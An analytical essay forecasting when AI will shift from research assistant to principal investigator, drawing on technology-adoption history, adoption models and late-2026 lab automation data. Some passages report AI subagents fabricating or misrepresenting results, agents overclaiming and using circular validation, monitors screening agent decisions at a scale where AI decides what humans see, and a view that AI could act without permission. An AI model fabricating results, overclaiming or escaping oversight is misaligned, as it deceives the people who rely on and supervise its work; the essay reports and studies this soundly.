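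Granovetter's results are so sensitive partly because everyone in his model follows their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) made each decision slightly random, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew groups of 100 people from Granovetter's critical case, in which thresholds average 25% with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. Only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation without randomness, but practically all of them did within 25 rounds when it was added, because a few people joined early by chance and raised participation enough to meet other people's thresholds. Groups of 1,000 needed only 10 rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. If AI adoption works in this way, attitudes are a better guide to the behaviour of a large field than to that of a handful of laboratories.

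### How fast American horses disappeared

The best-known historical comparison for a sudden change in use comes from *Horses*, an essay in which Jones wrote that 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* shows a smaller fall of 60%, from 13.5 million horses on American farms in 1930 to 5.4 million in 1950. The combined number of horses and mules also fell by 60%, from 18.9 million in 1930 to 7.6 million in 1950 (the 1950 figure is from USDA's *Horses and Mules*).

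A fall of almost 90% did happen, but it took about 40 years. The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, as Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report, and was down to 3.3 million in 1958. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, gives figures from which one can work out the pace:

| Period | Total fall | Average fall per year | Animals lost per year |
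|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1940 | 44% | 3% | 0.6 million |
| 1940–1950 | 46% | 6% | 0.7 million |
| 1950–1958 | 57% | 10% | 0.6 million |

The percentage rate of decline more than tripled, while the number of horses fell in nearly a straight line. Anyone who cites horses as a case of sudden collapse or gradual decline should therefore specify the measure.

The number of horses is also an imperfect measure of how much work they did. In 1956, two thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. Farmers kept animals they hardly used, so the use of horses fell faster than their number.

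The change was abrupt away from farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of non-farm horses fell by 82%, from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. One likely reason is that farmers could breed their own horses and grow the feed, while a city haulage firm had to buy both. The same invention can thus displace the old method within five years in one setting but take several decades in another.

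### Why tractors took so long

American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, by which time they outnumbered horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Better machines explain part of this growth. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough a field but not weed between rows of crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do both. General-purpose tractors like it made up 38% of sales in 1935 and 85% in 1940.

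Yet tractors improved most in value for money long before most farmers bought one. Manuelli and Seshadri show in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that the quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little afterwards. Inflation-adjusted farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses took more labour than tractors, so higher wages made horses more expensive to use.

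Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers choose the cheapest combination of horses, tractors, labour and land, with nothing to delay them. Given the actual changes in wages, prices and quality, the model reproduces both the slow start and the later acceleration of tractor adoption. A long lag may therefore mean that the old way is still cheaper, rather than that people are resisting a technology or failing to understand it. Similarly, a rise in researchers' pay or a fall in the cost of computing could lead to rapid adoption of AI without any improvement in the AI models.

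Olmstead and Rhode add that horses and their feed became cheaper as tractors reduced the demand for horses. This helps explain why earlier studies found little difference in cost between using horses and using tractors, even as tractors were taking over. Similarly, if AI reduced the demand for human analysts, their pay might fall, and laboratories would then have less reason to replace them.

Farmers also had little reason to get rid of a healthy horse. Olmstead and Rhode treat the spread of tractors as the replacement of ageing equipment, and conclude that the shift was much faster than most historians had thought. If horses work for 15 years, for example, and every farmer stops buying them today, a third of the horses will still be working in ten years.

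Slow turnover would delay the change in universities even more. If principal investigators hold their posts for 30 years, and AI fills every vacancy from now on, people will still hold five sixths of the posts after five years. A forecaster should therefore look at new projects, posts and laboratories, where the choice between people and AI is still open, because the totals will change much later.

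Tractors did not spread unusually slowly. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 21 innovations that took 15 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, and another of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took 4 to 12 years, depending on the place.

### How far people resemble horses

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that AI is unlikely to replace people the way engines replaced horses. He says engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better at every task by about the same factor. He expects people to fare better because AI's advantage over them varies greatly from task to task, so they can specialise in the work where that advantage is smallest.

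The history of the tractor fits this argument poorly, because it shows that uneven ability can delay replacement without ruling it out. For years tractors were good at ploughing but useless for weeding between rows, and many farms kept horses for the work that tractors couldn't do. Farms needed those horses only until somebody designed a tractor for the remaining jobs.

Tabarrok's other reasons are stronger. Unlike horses, people can use new technology. They also own the AI systems, and may spend the proceeds on things that other people make. Even horses benefited from new technology for a time. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse towing a canal boat could pull about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, but cargo traffic increased so much that demand for horses held steady or grew. These arguments give some reason to expect that people will still have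 valuable work, but they don't show that people will keep any particular role, such as principal investigator.

### Whether steady progress means gradual change

A sudden change in use could also come from a jump in the technology itself. In 2020 AI Impacts published a survey of 38 historical trends, such as the size of ships, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. The researchers extrapolated each trend and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. They found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons in 1945. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. But AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody thought they might contain one, so the share among all technologies is probably lower.

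Large jumps are thus uncommon, but they do happen. It is harder to predict what will happen without one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question at length in 2021.

Christiano expects the effects of AI to build up visibly. Because people work hard to build anything valuable, they should build an AI that does a job fairly well, and is already worth a great deal, shortly before one that does it extremely well. Poor cars, for example, were on the roads long before good ones. In 2018, Christiano proposed testing this view with the prediction that world economic output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" path requires growth of 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate.

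Yudkowsky accepted that many measures of AI would rise smoothly but denied that this made the consequences gradual. He argued that nobody knew which point on a smooth curve would bring an important new ability, just as nobody could have predicted the moon landing from a graph of brain size in apes. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back AI's effect on the economy. The four-year doubling might therefore never happen, because AI could become powerful enough to act without anyone's permission before most industries had made much use of it.

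Slow adoption therefore doesn't settle the argument in Christiano's favour. The longer organisations wait, the more unused capability builds up, and the larger the change when they act. Investment can have a similar effect. Few people invest in a new method while it is worse than the old one, but once it is better, investment rises sharply and progress speeds up. The history of the tractor, however, supports Christiano. Farmers bought hundreds of thousands of crude machines years before better ones replaced their last horses, so anyone watching sales had plenty of warning.

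The two men found one prediction that could test their views. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who had thought both views equally likely should then have favoured Yudkowsky's by about two to one. But the result concerns how fast a skill improved, and is little evidence of how fast people put it to use.

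### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted. They argue that adoption moves only as fast as organisations and laws change. Factories, for instance, took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. In a later guide to the essay, they kept their main claim but explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable.

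Cotra and Narayanan discussed the argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan predicted that AI would transform the economy gradually over decades, whatever happened inside AI companies. He gave two main reasons. First, AI agents have to learn to handle unusual cases, and much of that learning can happen only on the job in real organisations. Second, mistakes do more harm in some jobs than in others. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes a few minutes, while a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money.

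Cotra replied that the timing of the first drastic consequences depends on the fastest sectors, even though the slowest determine when AI has replaced the last job. She worried that companies would use AI mainly to develop better AI and put little effort into products, so the public would see few effects for some years and then a great many at once.

Narayanan also said he would change his mind if, within a year or two, a general assistant could send emails and book flights reliably enough for him to want to use it. Evidence that AI companies were rapidly letting AI make decisions across broad areas, including purchasing and the work of a team leader, would also change his mind.

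The adoption data since then are mixed. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites research showing that AI has spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer did. But the number of users can overstate how much AI is used. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their essay that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. This fits Mollick's observation that most organisations had changed little.

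Inside AI companies, adoption has been closer to what Cotra feared. In little more than a year, Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code, and by August 2026 it led about a quarter of the company's research and development work. That partly meets Narayanan's second condition, although people still supervised all of the work. So far, his case holds up well for the economy as a whole but poorly for the companies that build AI. The historical range of 15 to 30 years is far too long for a laboratory inside an AI company, but a forecast for a university department should start from it and then adjust for how freely the department can change its methods.

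### When adoption outruns adjustment

Fast adoption can cause harm even if the final amount of automation is the same. Levy Yeyati models an economy in which AI eventually takes over 35% of the work, and the share *a* of this change that has already happened grows as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa\, a(1-a)$$

Going from 10% to 90% then takes about 4.4/κ years. Levy Yeyati compares a slow transition of 14.6 years, close to the historical average for new technologies, with a fast one of 4.4 years. At its peak, the slow transition displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year, and the fast one 8.8%.

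Displaced workers have to retrain, and retraining places are limited. In the main scenario, the economy can retrain at most 2.6% of the workforce each year, just enough for the peak of the slow transition. The fast transition creates a long queue. Some workers give up waiting and leave the labour force for good. They make up 8% of all displaced workers in the slow transition and 26% in the fast one. With half as many places, these shares are 24% and 45%.

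Each extra person in the queue also delays everyone else. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.3 years of average earnings. An employer who decides to automate has no reason to consider that cost, so firms may adopt AI sooner than is good for society.

A faster transition also brings the benefits of AI forward. Levy Yeyati calculates that the fast path is worth its costs if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least another 7.2%. This figure includes a value for the time of people who no longer work. The threshold is 12% if only market output is counted. The paper's two scenarios based on OECD estimates have gains of 4.1% and 9.4%.

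These results depend heavily on assumptions. Levy Yeyati tries a range of retraining capacities because nobody has measured the real one. Reducing the share of work that AI eventually takes over from 35% to 25% cuts the required gain from 7.2% to 3.8%. The model also fixes the speed of adoption in advance, although long queues of displaced workers might lead to strikes or new laws that slow it.

### Dependence that is hard to reverse

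People who hand over their work to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves. Park, Kim and Han (2026) cite several examples in *The enrichment paradox*. Doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to look for growths in the colon found 21% fewer when they had to work without it. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it.

Park and colleagues model this loss with two quantities that run from 0 to 1, human skill *H* and the share *D* of work that people delegate:

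$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

In the first equation, people learn from the work they still do and forget as they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when AI's capability *K* exceeds their own skill, and also when others around them delegate. Delegation reduces skill, and lower skill makes delegation more attractive, so this feedback creates a tipping point rather than an ordinary threshold.

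In simulations with some random variation, human skill settled at these levels:

| AI capability (*K*) | Remaining human skill (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the simulation, which included random variation, human skill fell most steeply at an AI capability of about 0.85. Without that variation, the equations give a critical point of 1, where AI is as good as a fully skilled person. Reserving 20% of the work for people preserved 92% more skill than in the baseline simulation.

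There are good reasons to doubt the exact threshold of 0.85. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting in each profession from a single observation, and any such model could fit one observation. They measured AI's capability with exams and coding tests, on which GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. If 0.85 were the true threshold for professional work, AI would have crossed it more than three years ago. More likely, the tests overstate how well AI does the whole job. Park and colleagues also assumed that people with almost no skill learn extremely slowly, which makes the loss of skill nearly irreversible in their model. Schools teach complete beginners all the time, though they need teachers who still have the skill.

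The break-even rule alone can lead to a milder form of dependence. Suppose a laboratory's staff can do an analysis by hand in an hour, or spend 20 minutes instructing an AI and checking its work. The laboratory hands the analysis to AI once AI succeeds more than a third of the time. After some years without practice, the staff need two hours to do it by hand. The break-even success rate then falls to 17%, provided they can still check the results as quickly as before. If a change in the data later cut AI's success rate to 25%, the laboratory would keep using AI, though it would not have adopted AI at that rate when its staff could still do the analysis in an hour.

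## Judging the move from research assistant to principal investigator

In late 2025, AI was a research assistant. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 could meaningfully help researchers under expert oversight, but warned that it sometimes followed unproductive lines of reasoning unless someone corrected it. A year later, AI agents plan and run whole experiments, and some direct teams of other agents. Whether any of them is a principal investigator depends on who carries out the role's six duties, which range from choosing the question to answering for the outcome. AI has advanced most in research where people have already chosen the question and the measure of success.

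### How much of the work AI leads

The broadest evidence is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which applies the automation levels AL0 to AL5 to the company's own work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude rated the automation level.

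Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI collaborates) or higher, though Claude still did none of the measured work alone.

Much of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, which looks like a threshold, could come from how tasks are counted. A task counts as AI-led only once it crosses the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose tasks follow a bell curve in how close AI is to leading them. If AI improves by a steady 1.7 standard deviations every six months, the AI-led share goes from 1% to 26% in one half-year and to about 85% in the next. This isn't a forecast, because the hardest tasks may be much further from the line than a bell curve implies.

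Claude's ratings of Claude also need outside checking. Most tasks were at AL3 in August, so a slightly generous grader could change the 26% figure considerably. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations at the company, where they would monitor these figures using internal data.

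Even an accurate index would not show whether AI makes the decisions that define a principal investigator. Wheatley reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) that one of Anthropic's concerns is that AI will start making these decisions, such as which direction to take AI research.

Human supervision of AI-led work can also be limited. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, according to IT之家. Another system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. These systems check for dangerous actions rather than bad science. But nobody could read a billion decisions, so at this scale AI largely determines which ones people see.

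### What agents finish without help

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete research tasks with no human intervention. The estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them by the time a person would need:

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
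| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered even more than the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the software that runs finished models for users.

These rates imply a much shorter time horizon than METR's tests do. If the tasks in the two rows typically take three and six hours, the constant-hazard curve gives a 50% horizon of 2.7 to 4 hours in October, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. It also gives a doubling time of about seven and a half months, twice METR's 3.6. The difference probably comes from the work rather than the models, since OpenAI's researchers hand over whatever they need done, which is less tidy than METR's tests.

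If the log-odds of success kept rising at the same pace, the success rate would take two to two and a half years to go from 10% to 90%. Research tasks as a group would then change over gradually, though some jobs, such as monitoring training runs, are already most of the way through the change.

Many longer tasks have needed human help to succeed. OpenAI published an earlier set of figures in September, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one intervention. High-level planning remained rare. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. These are probably most common in open-ended work, so the charts may overstate agents' success in the work where an investigator's judgement matters most.

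OpenAI's researchers still delegate a great deal to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, although OpenAI maintains that humans remain central to AI development. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Researchers also had more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

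### Planning a project and directing other agents

Agents do best when someone has set the goal and chosen how to score progress. With every new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic advises against treating it as a gain in real training.

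In a safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents had much more freedom. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The measure of success was the share of the gap that a training method recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

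Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Agents running on Claude recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were a test score of 60 and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings, proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment.

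The agents had an advantage in this comparison. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. More importantly for the investigator's role, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents could therefore tell whether each change had helped, which made judging results much easier.

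Some systems give an AI agent the title of principal investigator. *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson et al., 2025) describes one such system, in which this agent assembled a team of specialist agents, including an immunologist and a computational biologist, and led their meetings, while another agent criticised the plans. The team designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and two showed improved binding to recent variants of the virus in laboratory tests.

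People set the Virtual Lab's goal, gave the agents feedback and carried out the physical experiments. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than today's. So an AI could hold the title of principal investigator, and do some of the planning and assigning of work, well before AI could do the whole job.

### Choosing the next step

An investigator also makes many small decisions about what to try next. To test Claude on these decisions, Anthropic used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the session got back on course. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's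 next step or the researcher's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The gain is about 17 of the 129 moments. It is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision could have been better, so the percentages do not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Mythos Preview failed to improve on a known detour more than a third of the time. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

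Together, the two sets give a rough idea of how the model would do in ordinary research. Suppose a share *d* of all decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the former and 20% of the latter, it beats the researcher more than half the time only when

$$0.64d + 0.20(1-d) > 0.5$$

which requires *d* to be above 68%. Anthropic's researchers presumably go astray less often than that, so their own next step would usually be the better one. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion for somebody who is stuck, but giving second opinions is an assistant's job.

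### Judging results and stopping dead ends

Agents do much worse when they have an open question and no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

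Blind peer review would have been a weaker test. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones reviewers accept.

The group, called CRUX, ran two evaluations, each on one research question. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the kind of data fed to an AI model for tables has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for experiments, web access and the ability to create subagents.

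The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times. The agent in charge caught every case, which suggests that it could supervise routine work.

Yet the graders scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure:

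- The agents misjudged what makes research worth publishing. They tested ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
- They responded to setbacks without creativity. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.
- They did not abandon failing projects. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining days on a paper arguing that no good detector existed.
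- They managed their resources badly. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They drifted from their instructions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both papers broke the page limit.

The agents had plenty of warning that they were failing. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the flaws that the human graders later considered most serious. But the subagents listed these alongside many trivial flaws, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

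*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 800 runs, in which eight models each tried 100 research tasks. In 82.5% of the runs, the agent showed awareness of a problem but did not correct it. Agents overclaimed in 78% of the runs and used circular validation in 69%. Some of the models were small, such as GPT-5 mini, so the best agents of late 2026 may do better.

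Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The original researchers had much more time and computing power, but more of either would probably not have helped agents that left so much of their budget unused.

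Twelve of the collaborators recorded predictions before the experiments. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so even people who study AI agents had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

To check whether a stronger model or better agent software would have changed the outcome, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real-world dataset, a clear improvement, but it still ran underpowered experiments and made no new contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. The group could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities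 in frontier AI research.

Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Those tasks were a different kind of work from the shadow evaluations, so repeating the shadow evaluations with these models would be more informative.

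The failures in the shadow evaluations are consistent with the agents' success in Anthropic's safety project. In both cases agents formed hypotheses and designed experiments, but in the safety project they could tell from a number when an idea had failed. In the shadow evaluations they had no such number, so they had to judge for themselves whether a result was interesting, whether a negative finding reflected a bad idea or a bad test, and whether to start again. AI researchers at METR gave a similar account from inside a company. Globaia reports that Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life" in AI's autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

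### Choosing the question

OpenAI has announced that its AI made progress on long-open questions in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Mathematical results like these might seem to show that AI can already do an investigator's whole job.

But people had posed those problems long before and had already judged them worth solving, so it makes little difference whether a person or a model chooses which one to work on. Mathematics is also unusual in that software can check a proof, which removes most of the work of judging the result. Stronger evidence would be a question that an AI posed and that mathematicians then chose to work on.

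People also chose the research question in Anthropic's safety project, the Virtual Lab and the shadow evaluations. Choosing the question is the duty that most clearly separates an investigator from an assistant, so these trials don't test that duty, and the evidence on whether AI can do it is indirect.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas deserve months of work, remains scarce. Coming up with ideas does not seem to be the obstacle. Both graders in the shadow evaluations found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and Anthropic says that its staff, working with AI, now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic thinks people are still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

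Anthropic also gives two reasons why this advantage may not protect the human role for long. The first is that AI research rarely advances through great insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at that. The second is that taste may be an ordinary skill that AI fails at for a time and then learns, as it did with explaining jokes.

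The argument about incremental progress is plausible for AI development, where researchers can often measure whether a change helped, though Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of that work depends on open-ended research. The argument is weaker for fields such as history or ecology, which often have no score to improve. The only measurements of growth in taste are the two results from the next-step test, and choosing the next step in an investigation is much easier than choosing what to investigate.

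### Which duties have passed to AI

By late 2026 the duties stood roughly as follows:

| Duty | Who does it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People, with ideas from AI | People chose the problem in every trial described here |
| Planning | AI, where success has a clear measure | Agents designed every experiment in the safety project (April 2026) |
| Assigning work | AI, among other agents | The lead agents caught all five false reports from subagents (summer 2026) |
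| Judging results | AI where people have fixed a way to score them, otherwise people | 97% of the gap closed in the scored safety project (April 2026), against two rejected papers (summer 2026) |
| Stopping dead ends | Mostly people | Neither agent in the shadow evaluations restarted its project |
| Answering for the outcome | People | No institution has taken over this duty from them |

AI has become something like a capable project manager for well-defined research, but not a principal investigator. Nobody has shown that it can choose good questions and investigate them without a person to notice when a project has gone wrong.

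*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would gradually move from being assistants to developing AI autonomously. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. The interviews took place before the large rise in AI-led work in 2026.

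The little evidence on the skill of choosing also suggests gradual improvement. A rise from 51% to 64% in five months is fast but not a jump. Progress could speed up if AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use their verdicts to train agents by reinforcement learning, as they already do with computer-checked answers. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in their reviewers' consistent rejections, but both papers they reviewed were poor, so the reviewers may reject everything.

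A gradual rise in skill could still produce a sudden handover, because a badly chosen question is expensive. Suppose an investigator takes 20 hours to settle on a question, or 5 hours to check one that AI proposes. In one case out of 20, a bad question passes the check and wastes 200 hours of work. Leaving out set-up costs, the break-even success rate is

$$\frac{5 + 0.05 \times 200}{20} = 75\%$$

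If AI gradually improved from 40% to 70%, the investigator would still have no reason to let it choose, but a few more points would change that.

The break-even rate also depends on how well AI recognises dead ends. If it abandoned bad projects after 50 hours instead of 200, the rate would fall from 75% to 38%. An AI that chose well only half the time would then be worth using, even if it had become no better at choosing. Agents currently recognise dead ends poorly, so improving that skill could move the threshold for choosing questions more than improving their choices would. It could also lead AI to take on both duties at about the same time.

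## Putting a date on the shift and watching for it

Nobody has a trend line for how well AI chooses research questions, so a dated forecast has to start with an earlier stage, when a person chooses the question and AI carries out the whole project.

### A worked forecast

Suppose each project takes a researcher 40 hours, or one working week. The latest figures from Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best models at about 40 hours, so an agent would finish roughly half of such projects. On the constant-hazard curve, the number of doublings *N* that takes a horizon *H* to a success rate *s* on tasks of length *T* is

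$$N = \log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{H}\cdot\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/s)}\right)$$

| Required success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |

Raising the requirement from 80% to 99% delays the date more than halving the pace of progress does. The shape of the curve matters most at high success rates. On a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, reaching 99% takes about 37 months even at the faster pace. If progress accelerated so that each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, reaching 99% on the constant-hazard curve would take 17 months instead of 22.

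Errors in the horizon itself change the date less. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest rate. Accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28–47%, which makes the date one to two months earlier. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the doubling time could change too.

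The break-even rule gives the required success rate. Suppose that instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 hours per project, and that one result in 20 hides an error that wastes six weeks of work, which averages 12 hours per project. The break-even rate is (20 + 12)/40, or 80%. If the hidden error wastes nearly ten weeks, the rate is 99%. If one laboratory assumed six weeks and another assumed nearly ten, but they agreed on everything else, their dates would be 16 months apart at the latest rate of progress. If better tests cut the 20 hours to 10, the break-even rate would fall from 80% to 55%, which AI would reach within a month.

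A forecaster also has to decide which horizon applies. OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a 50% horizon of only about 3.3 hours. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which was 133 times the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data. That puts the internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes, whereas the constant-hazard curve would give about an hour. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

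One can combine these uncertainties by giving each a faster and a slower value and calculating the date for all 16 combinations. The shorter adoption delay represents a team that already works with agents, and the longer one is the 15 months that the change in coding took at Anthropic.

| Uncertainty | Faster value | Slower value | Average effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required success rate | 80% | 99% | 24 months |
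| Current horizon | 40 hours | 3.3 hours | 19 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 7 months | 19 months |
| Adoption delay | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months |

The median is just over three years, or around the start of 2030. In four of the 16 combinations, the shift comes before the end of 2028, and in 14 it comes within five years. Weighting the combinations equally is arbitrary, and the values may be correlated, since a laboratory with strict requirements would probably also be slow to adopt. An estimate for a university department would need a much longer delay.

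The exercise is most useful for deciding what to find out next. A laboratory's median would fall to about two years if it learned that 80% success was enough, but only to about two and a half if it learned instead that the horizon would keep doubling every 3.6 months. The required success rate is also easier to learn, because the laboratory can time its own checks and look up what past errors cost.

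### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. That might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

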